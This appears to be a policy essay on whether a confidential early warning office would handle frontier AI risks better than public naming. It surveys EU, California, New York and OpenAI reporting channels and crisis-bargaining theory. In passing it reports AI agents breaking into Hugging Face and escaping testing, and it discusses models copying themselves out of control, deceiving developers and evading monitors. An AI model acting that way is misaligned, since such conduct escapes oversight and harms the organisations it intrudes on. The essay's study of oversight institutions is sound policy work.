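# Confidential early warning offices for frontier AI risks: would private warnings work better than public naming?

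## What a confidential early warning office would do

A confidential early warning office for frontier AI is a proposed institution that would collect signs of danger from advanced AI, check them, and privately warn the people able to act. It would issue public warnings only late, if at all. The office could be one independent official or a small team. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. A laboratory here means a company that develops these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

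The alternative is public naming, or publishing who is responsible for a danger or a failure so that outsiders press them to change. People who favour private warning expect laboratories to tell more, and sooner, to somebody who will not embarrass them, but those who favour naming expect laboratories to ignore a warning that nobody else can see. AI has too short a history to show who is right, so most of the evidence comes from diplomacy, aviation, nuclear power, banking and public health, where officials have long warned in private.

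### Why insiders often see the danger first

AI laboratories increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own engineering and AI research, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), and no standard procedure exists for reporting on those models to outsiders. Some of the gravest dangers can arise during this internal use. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), misuse by the developer, and a model copying itself out of the company's control. The technical teams who work directly with the models would learn of such things first. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warned that policymakers and the public may be seeing only "the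 tip of the iceberg".

That incident also shows that a victim can notice a problem before the developer's own employees do. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recounted that the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and that OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents were responsible. An office that accepted warnings only from laboratory employees would have learned of the incident late.

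In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) support the general claim that employees are best at detecting problems with figures from other industries, where whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud to light and internal audits 16.5%. But fraud is easier to recognise, because a bookkeeper who finds a forged invoice knows that it is wrong. A tester who sees a model behave strangely may not know what the behaviour means, and equally expert colleagues may disagree about it.

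The tester usually cannot point to a broken law either. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, made this complaint in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that laboratories hold much non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share it with governments. They also wrote that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it centres on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

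The signers asked for an anonymous route to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that once an adequate route existed, employees should use it first, and they claimed protection for releasing confidential information only if it failed. Until such a route existed, they said, employees should stay free to go to the public. So the people most likely to use an early warning office have already asked for something close to one, provided they can go public if it fails.

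In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body. It is unclear whether American law would have protected that person. The federal statute that covers warnings of "substantial and specific danger" applies only to government employees. Protections for private-sector workers cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations, with New York an exception. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers safety disclosures only when the risk is of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An early warning office could hear the employee's concern whether or not the laboratory had broken a law, but a legislature would have to give it the power to protect the employee from dismissal.

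### The office's work, in order

The office would first need to receive warnings. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). The paper's list of possible senders includes the laboratories themselves, the outside evaluators they hire, independent security researchers, and government testers. Victims and rival laboratories belong on the list too. The IAPS researchers found that people who lack a trusted channel sometimes publish their concerns too early, which can alert malicious actors to the dangerous capability.

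Staff next have to check whether the evidence is genuine, whether they can reproduce it, and how bad the outcome could be. This requires people who understand the models and usually access to the model itself, which the laboratory controls. The laboratory may also infer from a request for access that somebody has talked to the office. Since the science of testing AI systems is immature, staff would often have to rely on judgment. The IAPS researchers point out that nobody currently has a clear role in settling disagreements between a hired evaluator and a laboratory about how serious a finding is.

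If the concern holds up, the office warns the laboratory. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, recommends first telling a designated senior employee responsible for safety, so that the company can respond. Serious or unresolved findings would go to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government. The paper concedes that this escalation outside the company may be hard to arrange while the assessments remain voluntary, since a laboratory can decline the terms.

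Going step by step is sensible for a flaw that will matter in six months, but it is dangerous when a model is already escaping. The office would then have to warn the laboratory and the government within the same hour. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to top officials, including the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

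The office's staff then follow up by asking what the laboratory changed, testing the change if they can, and telling the original source what happened. Without this step, they would know how many warnings they had sent but not whether any of them had worked.

The office's last task is to decide whether to publish a warning. The IAPS researchers give the best argument for waiting. Defenders need time to prepare, and they have it only while malicious actors either do not know that a dangerous capability exists or cannot get access to a system that has it. Publishing a warning would reveal that the capability exists. This argument no longer applies once defenders have repaired the weakness or attackers have found it themselves. It is also weak where the danger is a laboratory's carelessness and the description would teach an attacker nothing. An office could account for these cases with a publication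 trigger, a rule fixed in advance for when a private warning becomes public. The trigger might be a deadline or the laboratory's refusal to respond.

### Keeping the source secret and keeping the content secret

An early warning office can promise to keep secret who raised a concern (source confidentiality), what the concern is (content confidentiality), or both. For example, it could publish a full account of a failed safety test without revealing who described it. It could also accept a report from a laboratory under the laboratory's own name and share the technical findings only with a few officials who have security clearance.

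The distinction matters because the usual arguments for secrecy support different promises of confidentiality. Fear of retaliation justifies hiding the employee's identity, but not the danger. The risk of teaching attackers justifies hiding technical detail, but not the existence or age of a warning. Sparing a laboratory embarrassment requires hiding its name, which is part of the warning's content, and that promise is the most open to abuse.

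In practice, a precise description of a concern often identifies the person who raised it. If only three people ran a test, their manager can easily guess which of them reported it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests having a surrogate speak for the dissenter during the proceedings so that the dissenter can stay anonymous. This hides the dissenter's voice and face, but they may still be identifiable if few people knew the information.

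A dispute at OpenAI may show how exposed such people can be. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) says that the company dismissed three safety researchers shortly after its president had signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with outside auditors or evaluators. One of the three had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. Another says he learned that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, which they deny. Koch, Turner and Scorah campaign for whistleblowers, and nobody has established that the dismissals were retaliation. Even without proof, the dismissals could frighten a colleague who is considering calling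 an outside office, and source confidentiality has to work for that colleague.

### How it differs from its neighbours

An early warning office can only warn. Unlike a regulator, it cannot make or enforce rules, issue orders or impose fines. It can therefore warn about a danger even when no rule has been broken, but it has no remedy if a laboratory ignores the warning.

A whistleblower hotline takes reports from insiders and passes them to an authority. For example, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026) reported in September that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, was inviting AI workers to report unsafe conduct confidentially. Because the reports go to a law enforcer, an engineer who wants a training run stopped but does not want colleagues sued might hesitate to use the portal.

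An early warning office would do most of its work before release, when there is no harm to record. Incident databases, by contrast, collect harms that have already happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting to monitor AI's effects after release.

An early warning office would work most like an ombudsman, an independent official who handles complaints, usually through inquiry and recommendation, without power to compel. An ombudsman normally starts with a person's grievance about past treatment, whereas an early warning office would start with a danger and might have no complainant. In that respect it would resemble the High Commissioner on National Minorities of the OSCE, Europe's main regional security organisation, who privately warns governments about ethnic tension that could turn violent.

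### Who would receive the warning, and who would have to act

The IAPS researchers proposed a clearinghouse inside the US government for reports of "dual-use" capabilities, meaning abilities of an AI model that seriously threaten security or public safety and may also serve defence. A coordinator would receive and sort the reports, and agencies with expertise in each kind of risk would have to respond. In their example, a laboratory discovers partway through training that a model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The laboratory tells the coordinator, who tells CISA. CISA confirms the finding and alerts the National Security Council, the laboratory tightens its security, and federal agencies use the model to find and repair the weaknesses. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model and achieves little with it.

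This scenario optimistically assumes that the laboratory reports itself promptly and that the agencies know their jobs. The plan is weaker against a model that deceives its operators or acts on its own, because no existing agency is clearly responsible for that risk. The IAPS researchers expect the developer itself to be the main responder to a loss of control, so a warning about this gravest kind of danger would go through the government and back to the laboratory that sent it.

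Easterly's August 2026 plan would make one senior White House official accountable for acting on warnings. Every week, an AI risks council of technical leaders from the laboratories and senior intelligence and security officials would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones. The council would write a classified assessment of the most dangerous plausible scenarios for the White House official, who could order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly argues that this needs no new agency or statute. The process would be fast, and everybody would know whose decision it was. But the council would depend on what the laboratories' leaders chose to share, an employee worried about those leaders would have no seat, and the accountable official would serve the president.

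A hotline is at the other extreme. *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) argues for one, and the nearest working service is *Third Opinion*, run by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). An insider submits a question through an anonymous online tool, without revealing confidential information. AIWI and the insider choose independent experts together, and AIWI passes questions and answers between the insider and the experts. According to the announcement, *Launching Third Opinion*, AIWI shares a question only with people the insider has approved, and using the service creates no duty to act on the answer. This protects the source very well, but because nobody has to act, a frightening answer may go no further than the person who asked.

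Hastings-Woodhouse designed a dissent channel for a different setting, a single US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Her channel would have to resolve objections, whereas many government dissent channels only ensure that leaders hear them. She modelled it on a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement and the objector can appeal. Of the four designs, hers gives the objector the strongest claim to an answer, though the answer comes from inside the organisation they are criticising.

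Other proposals would send warnings to different recipients. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion center. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, propose that Washington and Beijing voluntarily notify each other of urgent incidents, with no obligation to respond. They note that Chinese officials did not answer calls on the existing hotline during crises in 1999 and 2001.

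No dedicated early warning office for AI appears to exist as of December 2026, though an advice service, a state portal, and a scientific panel that can alert the EU's AI regulator each provide part of one. The closest American equivalent is the small federal center that assesses new AI models. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), in November the center's staff were reporting to the White House, it had no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research.

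### Five tests

Any such office, and any older body that resembles one, can be put to the same five tests.

A low number of warnings may mean that laboratories are safe or that staff are afraid to report. Most people also raise concerns with their employer first. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to laboratories to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that three quarters of those who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had done so. An outside office should therefore expect to hear mainly about problems that internal channels have failed to fix.

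The EU's whistleblowing directive gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give substantive feedback. That timetable might suit a slow-moving concern, but it would be useless during an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. In that case, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

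The most important test for safety is how often someone acts. It is also the hardest to score, because a laboratory may have planned the repair anyway. Action also affects the number of signals, because people are less likely to report a problem if they expect nothing to happen. Ganz and Koch call this expectation the primary deterrent to whistleblowing.

The IAPS researchers worry that companies afraid of liability would report everything and overwhelm the coordinator. False alarms are also hard to count, because when a correct warning leads to a repair that prevents a disaster, it looks the same from outside as a false alarm.

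A confidential body has an accountability gap if outsiders cannot tell whether it acted well, badly or not at all. Ganz and Koch recommend publishing anonymised figures on cases received, outcomes and processing times. Because there are so few frontier laboratories, even those figures might reveal which one a warning concerned. The office could publish them after a delay, or let an independent auditor read the files and report on how staff handled them.

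## Confidential AI channels in force in 2026

Several parts of an early warning office already exist. The European Union has a panel of experts who can privately alert its AI regulator. California collects confidential reports from laboratories, and OpenAI has published rules for staff who want to raise a safety concern. The documents that set up these channels show who may use them and who has to respond, which helps identify what an office would add. It is harder to tell whether the channels work, because most opened within the past year or so and their operators have published almost no figures.

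### The EU scientific panel and its alerts

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that supports this work, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page describes most of them as academics. Yoshua Bengio is a member, and the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

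The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Under the legal text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or when a model appears to belong in the Act's class of models with systemic risk, whose developers have extra duties. Membership of that class depends partly on how much computation was used in training. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the law presumes a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

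People can raise an alert about a concrete risk even if no one has broken a rule and no harm has occurred. This improves on whistleblower laws that cover only illegal acts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can start preparing an alert at any time without a request from the Commission. The alert must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. A simple majority of members, 31 on a full panel of 60, must then vote for it. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface that the AI Office provides, and can later correct or withdraw it.

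The AI Office must evaluate the panel's alert and decide what to do within two weeks. If it asks for more information first, the two weeks start when the information arrives. If it decides to act, it informs the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and can then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or request changes. It can also close the alert without acting.

Two weeks is fast for a regulator but too slow for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, and that period begins only after the panel has gathered its evidence and voted. The regulation requires the panel to make rules for voting by "silence procedure", which could save some time because a proposal usually passes unless somebody objects by a deadline.

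The regulation is weakest on alerts that the AI Office rejects. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a request from the panel for information, and it must report regularly to the Board on such requests. It has neither duty when it closes an alert. An official could close a warning that most of the EU's experts had voted for, without explaining why or telling the member states. An early warning office could avoid this by requiring that every closed warning be sent, with reasons, to someone outside the body that closed it.

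### How far the panel depends on the Commission

The experts are independent of the laboratories, but much less independent of the regulator they are supposed to warn. They cannot be employees of a company that provides AI models or hold a contract with one that could affect their judgment, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide the panel's secretariat. The panel recommends a chair, but the Commission appoints them. The panel can adopt rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. Members serve two-year renewable terms, so an expert who wants another term has to remain acceptable to the Commission. The Commission can also dismiss members who break confidentiality, which would deter an expert from taking a confidential alert to the press.

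The Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members, most of whom have other jobs, are not paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative. This makes the panel far more likely to answer the AI Office's questions than to raise awkward ones of its own, though it does not suggest that the Commission would try to suppress an alert.

The panel cannot demand documents from a laboratory. A rapporteur, the member the secretariat puts in charge of a task, can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand them, but only if a third of the members agree (20 people on a full panel). The rapporteur must also show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office can refuse the request, and it can withhold documents from the rapporteur on security grounds after the laboratory has handed them over.

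If the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, may see the material. This protects trade secrets, but at least 28 of the 31 members who vote for an alert may have to do so without reading the confidential evidence for it. They would have to trust three colleagues, and some would reasonably abstain. A small early warning office would avoid this problem if its whole staff had clearance to read the evidence.

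The regulation also gives laboratory employees no confidential way to approach the panel. If three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing to gather evidence, but the Commission publishes who took part and what the hearing concluded.

### Whether the panel has issued an alert

No alert is publicly known as of early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work in some detail and mentions no alerts.

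But the panel could issue an alert without anyone outside knowing. The regulation lists what the secretariat must publish, including the experts' names, the rules of procedure and the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for business secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but the list does not mention alerts. A lawyer could argue that an alert counts as an opinion, since alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's listed tasks, though the exceptions would probably cover the interesting parts. This leaves an accountability gap, because outsiders cannot tell whether the panel has found nothing alarming or has issued an alert that the AI Office closed within two weeks.

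The panel has influenced the regulator in a less formal way. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about models escaping their developers' control. Members then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. These are good questions, but newspapers had already reported the incidents by October. The panel has not yet shown that it can detect a danger that a laboratory has not disclosed.

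The panel also started late. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until its own full investigative powers began in August 2026, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026, leaving it empty for ten of those twelve months.

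### What the AI Office can do with a warning

An alert helps only if the regulator receiving it has the power to act, and the AI Act may not cover some of the most worrying cases. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. It is unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The newspaper also found that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people.

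The laboratories' reports to the AI Office also have gaps. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. OpenAI may have believed it had nothing to report. An early warning office would be useful here because it could ask about an incident without first deciding whether the company had broken the law by not reporting it.

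Campaigners want the AI Office to rely less on what companies choose to tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

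In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted whistleblower tool through which people with a professional connection to an AI company can report suspected breaches of the Act directly to the Office, anonymously if they wish. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblowing directive has protected people who report such breaches. The tool provides the kind of intake channel that the panel lacks, but the tips go to the AI Office instead of the panel. It is also narrower than a qualified alert, because it concerns breaches of the law. A frightening but lawful result would be a better fit for the panel, but an engineer who has seen one has no formal way to reach the panel.

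An early warning office should copy the directive's protection for sources who go public in certain circumstances. The European appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists circumstances in which the law may protect them, including when the company or the authority fails to take appropriate action in time, when there is an imminent danger to the public interest, and when the source reasonably fears that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Because the source decides whether to publish, an authority that ignores a warning cannot count on it staying secret.

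### California's reports, summaries and protected employees

California relies mainly on companies to report on themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with additional duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted, the law gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is only required to review developers' reports.

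The definition of an incident leaves out most near misses. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury, and a catastrophe counts once it has caused harm. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but this counts only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

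The Hugging Face break-in is a hard case under this definition. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below the law's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. It could count only as deception, and lawyers could dispute that at length because the agents had escaped from a test. An early warning office would most want to hear about near misses like this one.

SB 53's rules on internal use come closer to a private warning. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company. They send these summaries every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that they choose and report to the agency in writing. Only officials with a specific need to know may see them. The agency therefore now receives some confidential information about models that the public has never used.

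However, the law does not specify what the agency should do with an alarming summary. It expressly allows Cal OES and the attorney general to pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but does not mention the summaries. The company writes both the assessment and the summary. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. An office with technical staff could read the summaries critically and ask to see the tests behind them.

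Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a working portal for incident reports and risk summaries, but gives no count of either. SB 53 exempts all these reports from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employee reports. Neither report has to cover the risk summaries. Until the first annual reports appear, outsiders have no official figure for how many incident reports California has received.

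The protections for employees are strong but cover few people. They apply only to a "covered employee", whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on a product team who happened to discover a dangerous behaviour might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of legal violations.

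Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. The company must share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter, except any the employee has accused. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to retaliation against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

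These protections apply when the employee tells the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. Neither Cal OES nor any private organisation is on that list. A legislature that created an early warning office would have to add it to the list, or employees would take a legal risk by calling it.

### New York, Washington and an international proposal

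New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The Act's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so until then the state's working channel is the attorney general's portal for AI workers.

Congress has been slower. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people across the country who report AI dangers, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) noted in January that it had not become law. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch were still urging Congress to act. The federal government's other tools are voluntary. Laboratories can let a federal testing centre examine their models before release, though the centre's independence is in doubt.

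The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary too. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are due. An auditor can find problems that no employee reports, but one that the laboratory hires and pays has an obvious reason to be lenient. Employees gain nothing from the arrangement unless the auditor agrees to hear from them in confidence.

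Each of these channels operates within a single jurisdiction, but the dangers may cross borders. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk's October newsletter, which draws on POLITICO, 20 other countries had signed the initiative and the EU backed it, while the United States opposed international regulation. Canada has separately proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. An international monitor could warn several governments at once, including those whose own laboratories did not cause the problem. But it would need access to laboratories, and most of the leading ones are American. Neither proposal has yet produced a usable channel.

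### What the laboratories promise their own staff

The laboratories' internal rules will largely determine which concerns reach an outside office. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier laboratory to publish its policy on raising concerns. In January 2026 it replaced that three-page policy with a thirteen-page one, which distinguishes misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns" and handles the two very differently.

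OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews people, and the company promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including those involving retaliation, staff may check on the person who made the report again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

When someone raises a safety concern, the company's Compliance team consults relevant experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, the team can end the review. Otherwise it can take the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation. The person who raised the concern will hear when the review has finished, but the policy sets no deadline.

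OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the difference. Safety concerns are often disagreements between experts, and a compliance officer is badly placed to overrule a research team. But the resulting review covers how the company made a decision, and a well-informed committee can follow every procedure and still decide to release a dangerous model. An early warning office could add a technical judgment from people who had no part in the decision.

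AIWI, the whistleblower charity behind Third Opinion, had reviewed the old policy with outside experts and given OpenAI its findings. It judged that the new version significantly or partially addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It praised the timelines, although the policy sets them only for misconduct. AIWI found no explicit commitment to several things that SB 53 requires, including monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. It also found no way for an employee to appeal an outcome. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of this in practice, but a worried employee has only the written policy to go by. The policy does go further than the law in one respect, by letting any employee use the anonymous line.

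Other laboratories are hard to compare with OpenAI because they had published so little. By January 2026, according to AIWI, Anthropic had released a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. That policy is narrower than OpenAI's, since a danger the rules don't cover might not count as a breach. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy. Their internal systems could be excellent, but outsiders, including employees' lawyers and prospective hires, had no way to check.

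OpenAI's policy also allows staff to report to regulators, law enforcement, legislatures and other government bodies without telling the company first. But it lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. An engineer who described a secret test to a non-profit early warning office could therefore face discipline, and California's SB 53 would probably not help, since non-profits are not among its protected recipients. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026, over what it called mishandled information, will have made this risk more vivid. A government office with legal authority to receive reports would count as an outside authority under OpenAI's policy, and a federal office would also be a protected recipient under SB 53. This is a strong argument for creating the office by statute, even though politicians can control a public body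 more easily than a non-profit.

Whether employees trust the internal channels is much harder to establish. The obvious place to start would be figures on how many people use OpenAI's anonymous line and what comes of their reports, but the company's policy does not commit it to publishing them. AIWI gives an indirect reason for caution, citing research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers report internally first, so they would make up most of the cases even if reporting externally were just as dangerous. The figure is therefore evidence that internal reporting can lead to retaliation, but not that it is riskier than the alternatives.

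Employees have a clearer legal reason to report outside their company. As AIWI explains, the US Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a major financial reform law, do not protect employees who report only within their company and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission. AIWI also quotes advice from the National Whistleblower Center to be wary of channels that company lawyers run, because those lawyers have to act in the company's interest. The laboratories ask staff to raise concerns internally first, but experienced advisers tell them to see a lawyer before doing so. A trusted outside office could give a nervous employee somewhere to start, if the law protected employees who contacted it.

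The table sets out the channels that people could use in December 2026.

| Channel | Who may report | Who receives it | Who must act | What is ever published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU qualified alert | The scientific panel, by majority vote | AI Office | AI Office must decide within two weeks of a complete alert, but may close it | No express duty to publish alerts |
| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to an AI company | AI Office | AI Office decides whether to pursue the report | No routine publication of reports |
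| SB 53 incident report | Developers, who must report, and the public | Cal OES | Cal OES must review developers' reports | Anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| SB 53 summary of internal-use risk | Large developers, which must report | Cal OES | Nobody has an express duty to act | No publication required |
| SB 53 employee disclosure | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Attorney general, a federal authority, or the company | Large developers must give monthly updates on internal reports | Anonymised annual report on those the attorney general reviews, from 2027 |
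| OpenAI's safety concerns process | OpenAI staff and contractors | Compliance team | Compliance reviews the concern and may escalate it | No commitment to publish |

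## Theory: when a private warning should work and when it should fail

Most channels open in 2026 deliver a warning to an official and leave the outcome to that official and the laboratory. Whether the laboratory fixes the problem depends on what it would gain and lose by doing so. Political scientists and economists have modelled similar choices by countries and factories for decades. Their models rest on explicit conditions, so one can check whether the AI industry meets them.

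### Giving way without losing face

In the usual theory of international crises, public threats are more credible than private ones. A leader who threatens another country in public will look weak at home if they back down, so the other side has a reason to believe them. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. A leader can drop a private threat without this penalty, so the other side can more easily doubt it.

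Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, pointed out that the country receiving the threat has an audience too. In his model of crisis bargaining, leaders who give in to a public threat suffer politically at home, while those who give in to a private one do not. Publicity therefore makes a threat more credible but also makes it harder for the other side to give in. Kurizaki showed that a private threat of limited credibility can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one. He illustrated this with the dispute between the United States and Britain over Alaska's border with Canada.

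Investors, customers, staff and rivals watch how a laboratory responds to risks. If an office privately warns that a new model can evade its monitors, managers can delay the release by six weeks and describe the delay as ordinary engineering. If a newspaper publishes the warning first, the same delay looks like an admission of fault, and managers may spend the six weeks disputing the evidence.

However, the states in Kurizaki's model can go to war. A leader who doubts a private threat may still give in, because being wrong could mean war. An office that can only warn has no comparable threat to make. The model therefore supports warning in private when someone powerful backs the warning, but it gives little reason to think that privacy alone would work.

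### Getting people to hand over evidence

Secrecy may also help the office learn about dangers. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Publishing them would have helped other countries respond, but the United States kept them secret. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. Disclosure would expose the violator, but it would also show how the state obtained the evidence. The violator could then move the activity out of a satellite's view or arrest the spy.

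Removing the sensitive details first seldom solves the problem, because those details often make an accusation believable, especially when the accuser has a stake in the outcome. Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that stores the evidence securely, has neutral experts check it against other sources, and publishes conclusions without the details. The body can leak occasionally and still be useful, as long as it makes the risk of sharing evidence low enough.

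Nuclear inspection provides some evidence for this. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that after the International Atomic Energy Agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

A laboratory that knew a foreign spy service had stolen a rival's model might face the same dilemma, and so might an outside evaluator whose contract forbids publishing test results. A vault would help both. But the vault publishes its conclusions, so the argument doesn't support hiding that a laboratory has ignored a danger.

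Even an office that kept every secret would receive a biased selection of evidence. Carnegie and Carson expect states to share evidence that incriminates their rivals and withhold evidence that incriminates themselves or their allies. Laboratories would probably do the same, reporting much more about their competitors than about their own near misses. The office would therefore need employees to report what their laboratories withhold.

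Carnegie and Carson also give a reason to keep some violations quiet. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, they argue that exposing cheats can weaken a rule, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. In their earlier slides, *Spotlight* (2014), they argue that an enforcer should always publicise a violation unless two conditions both hold: publicity will not make the violator comply, and other states are likely to respond with violations of their own.

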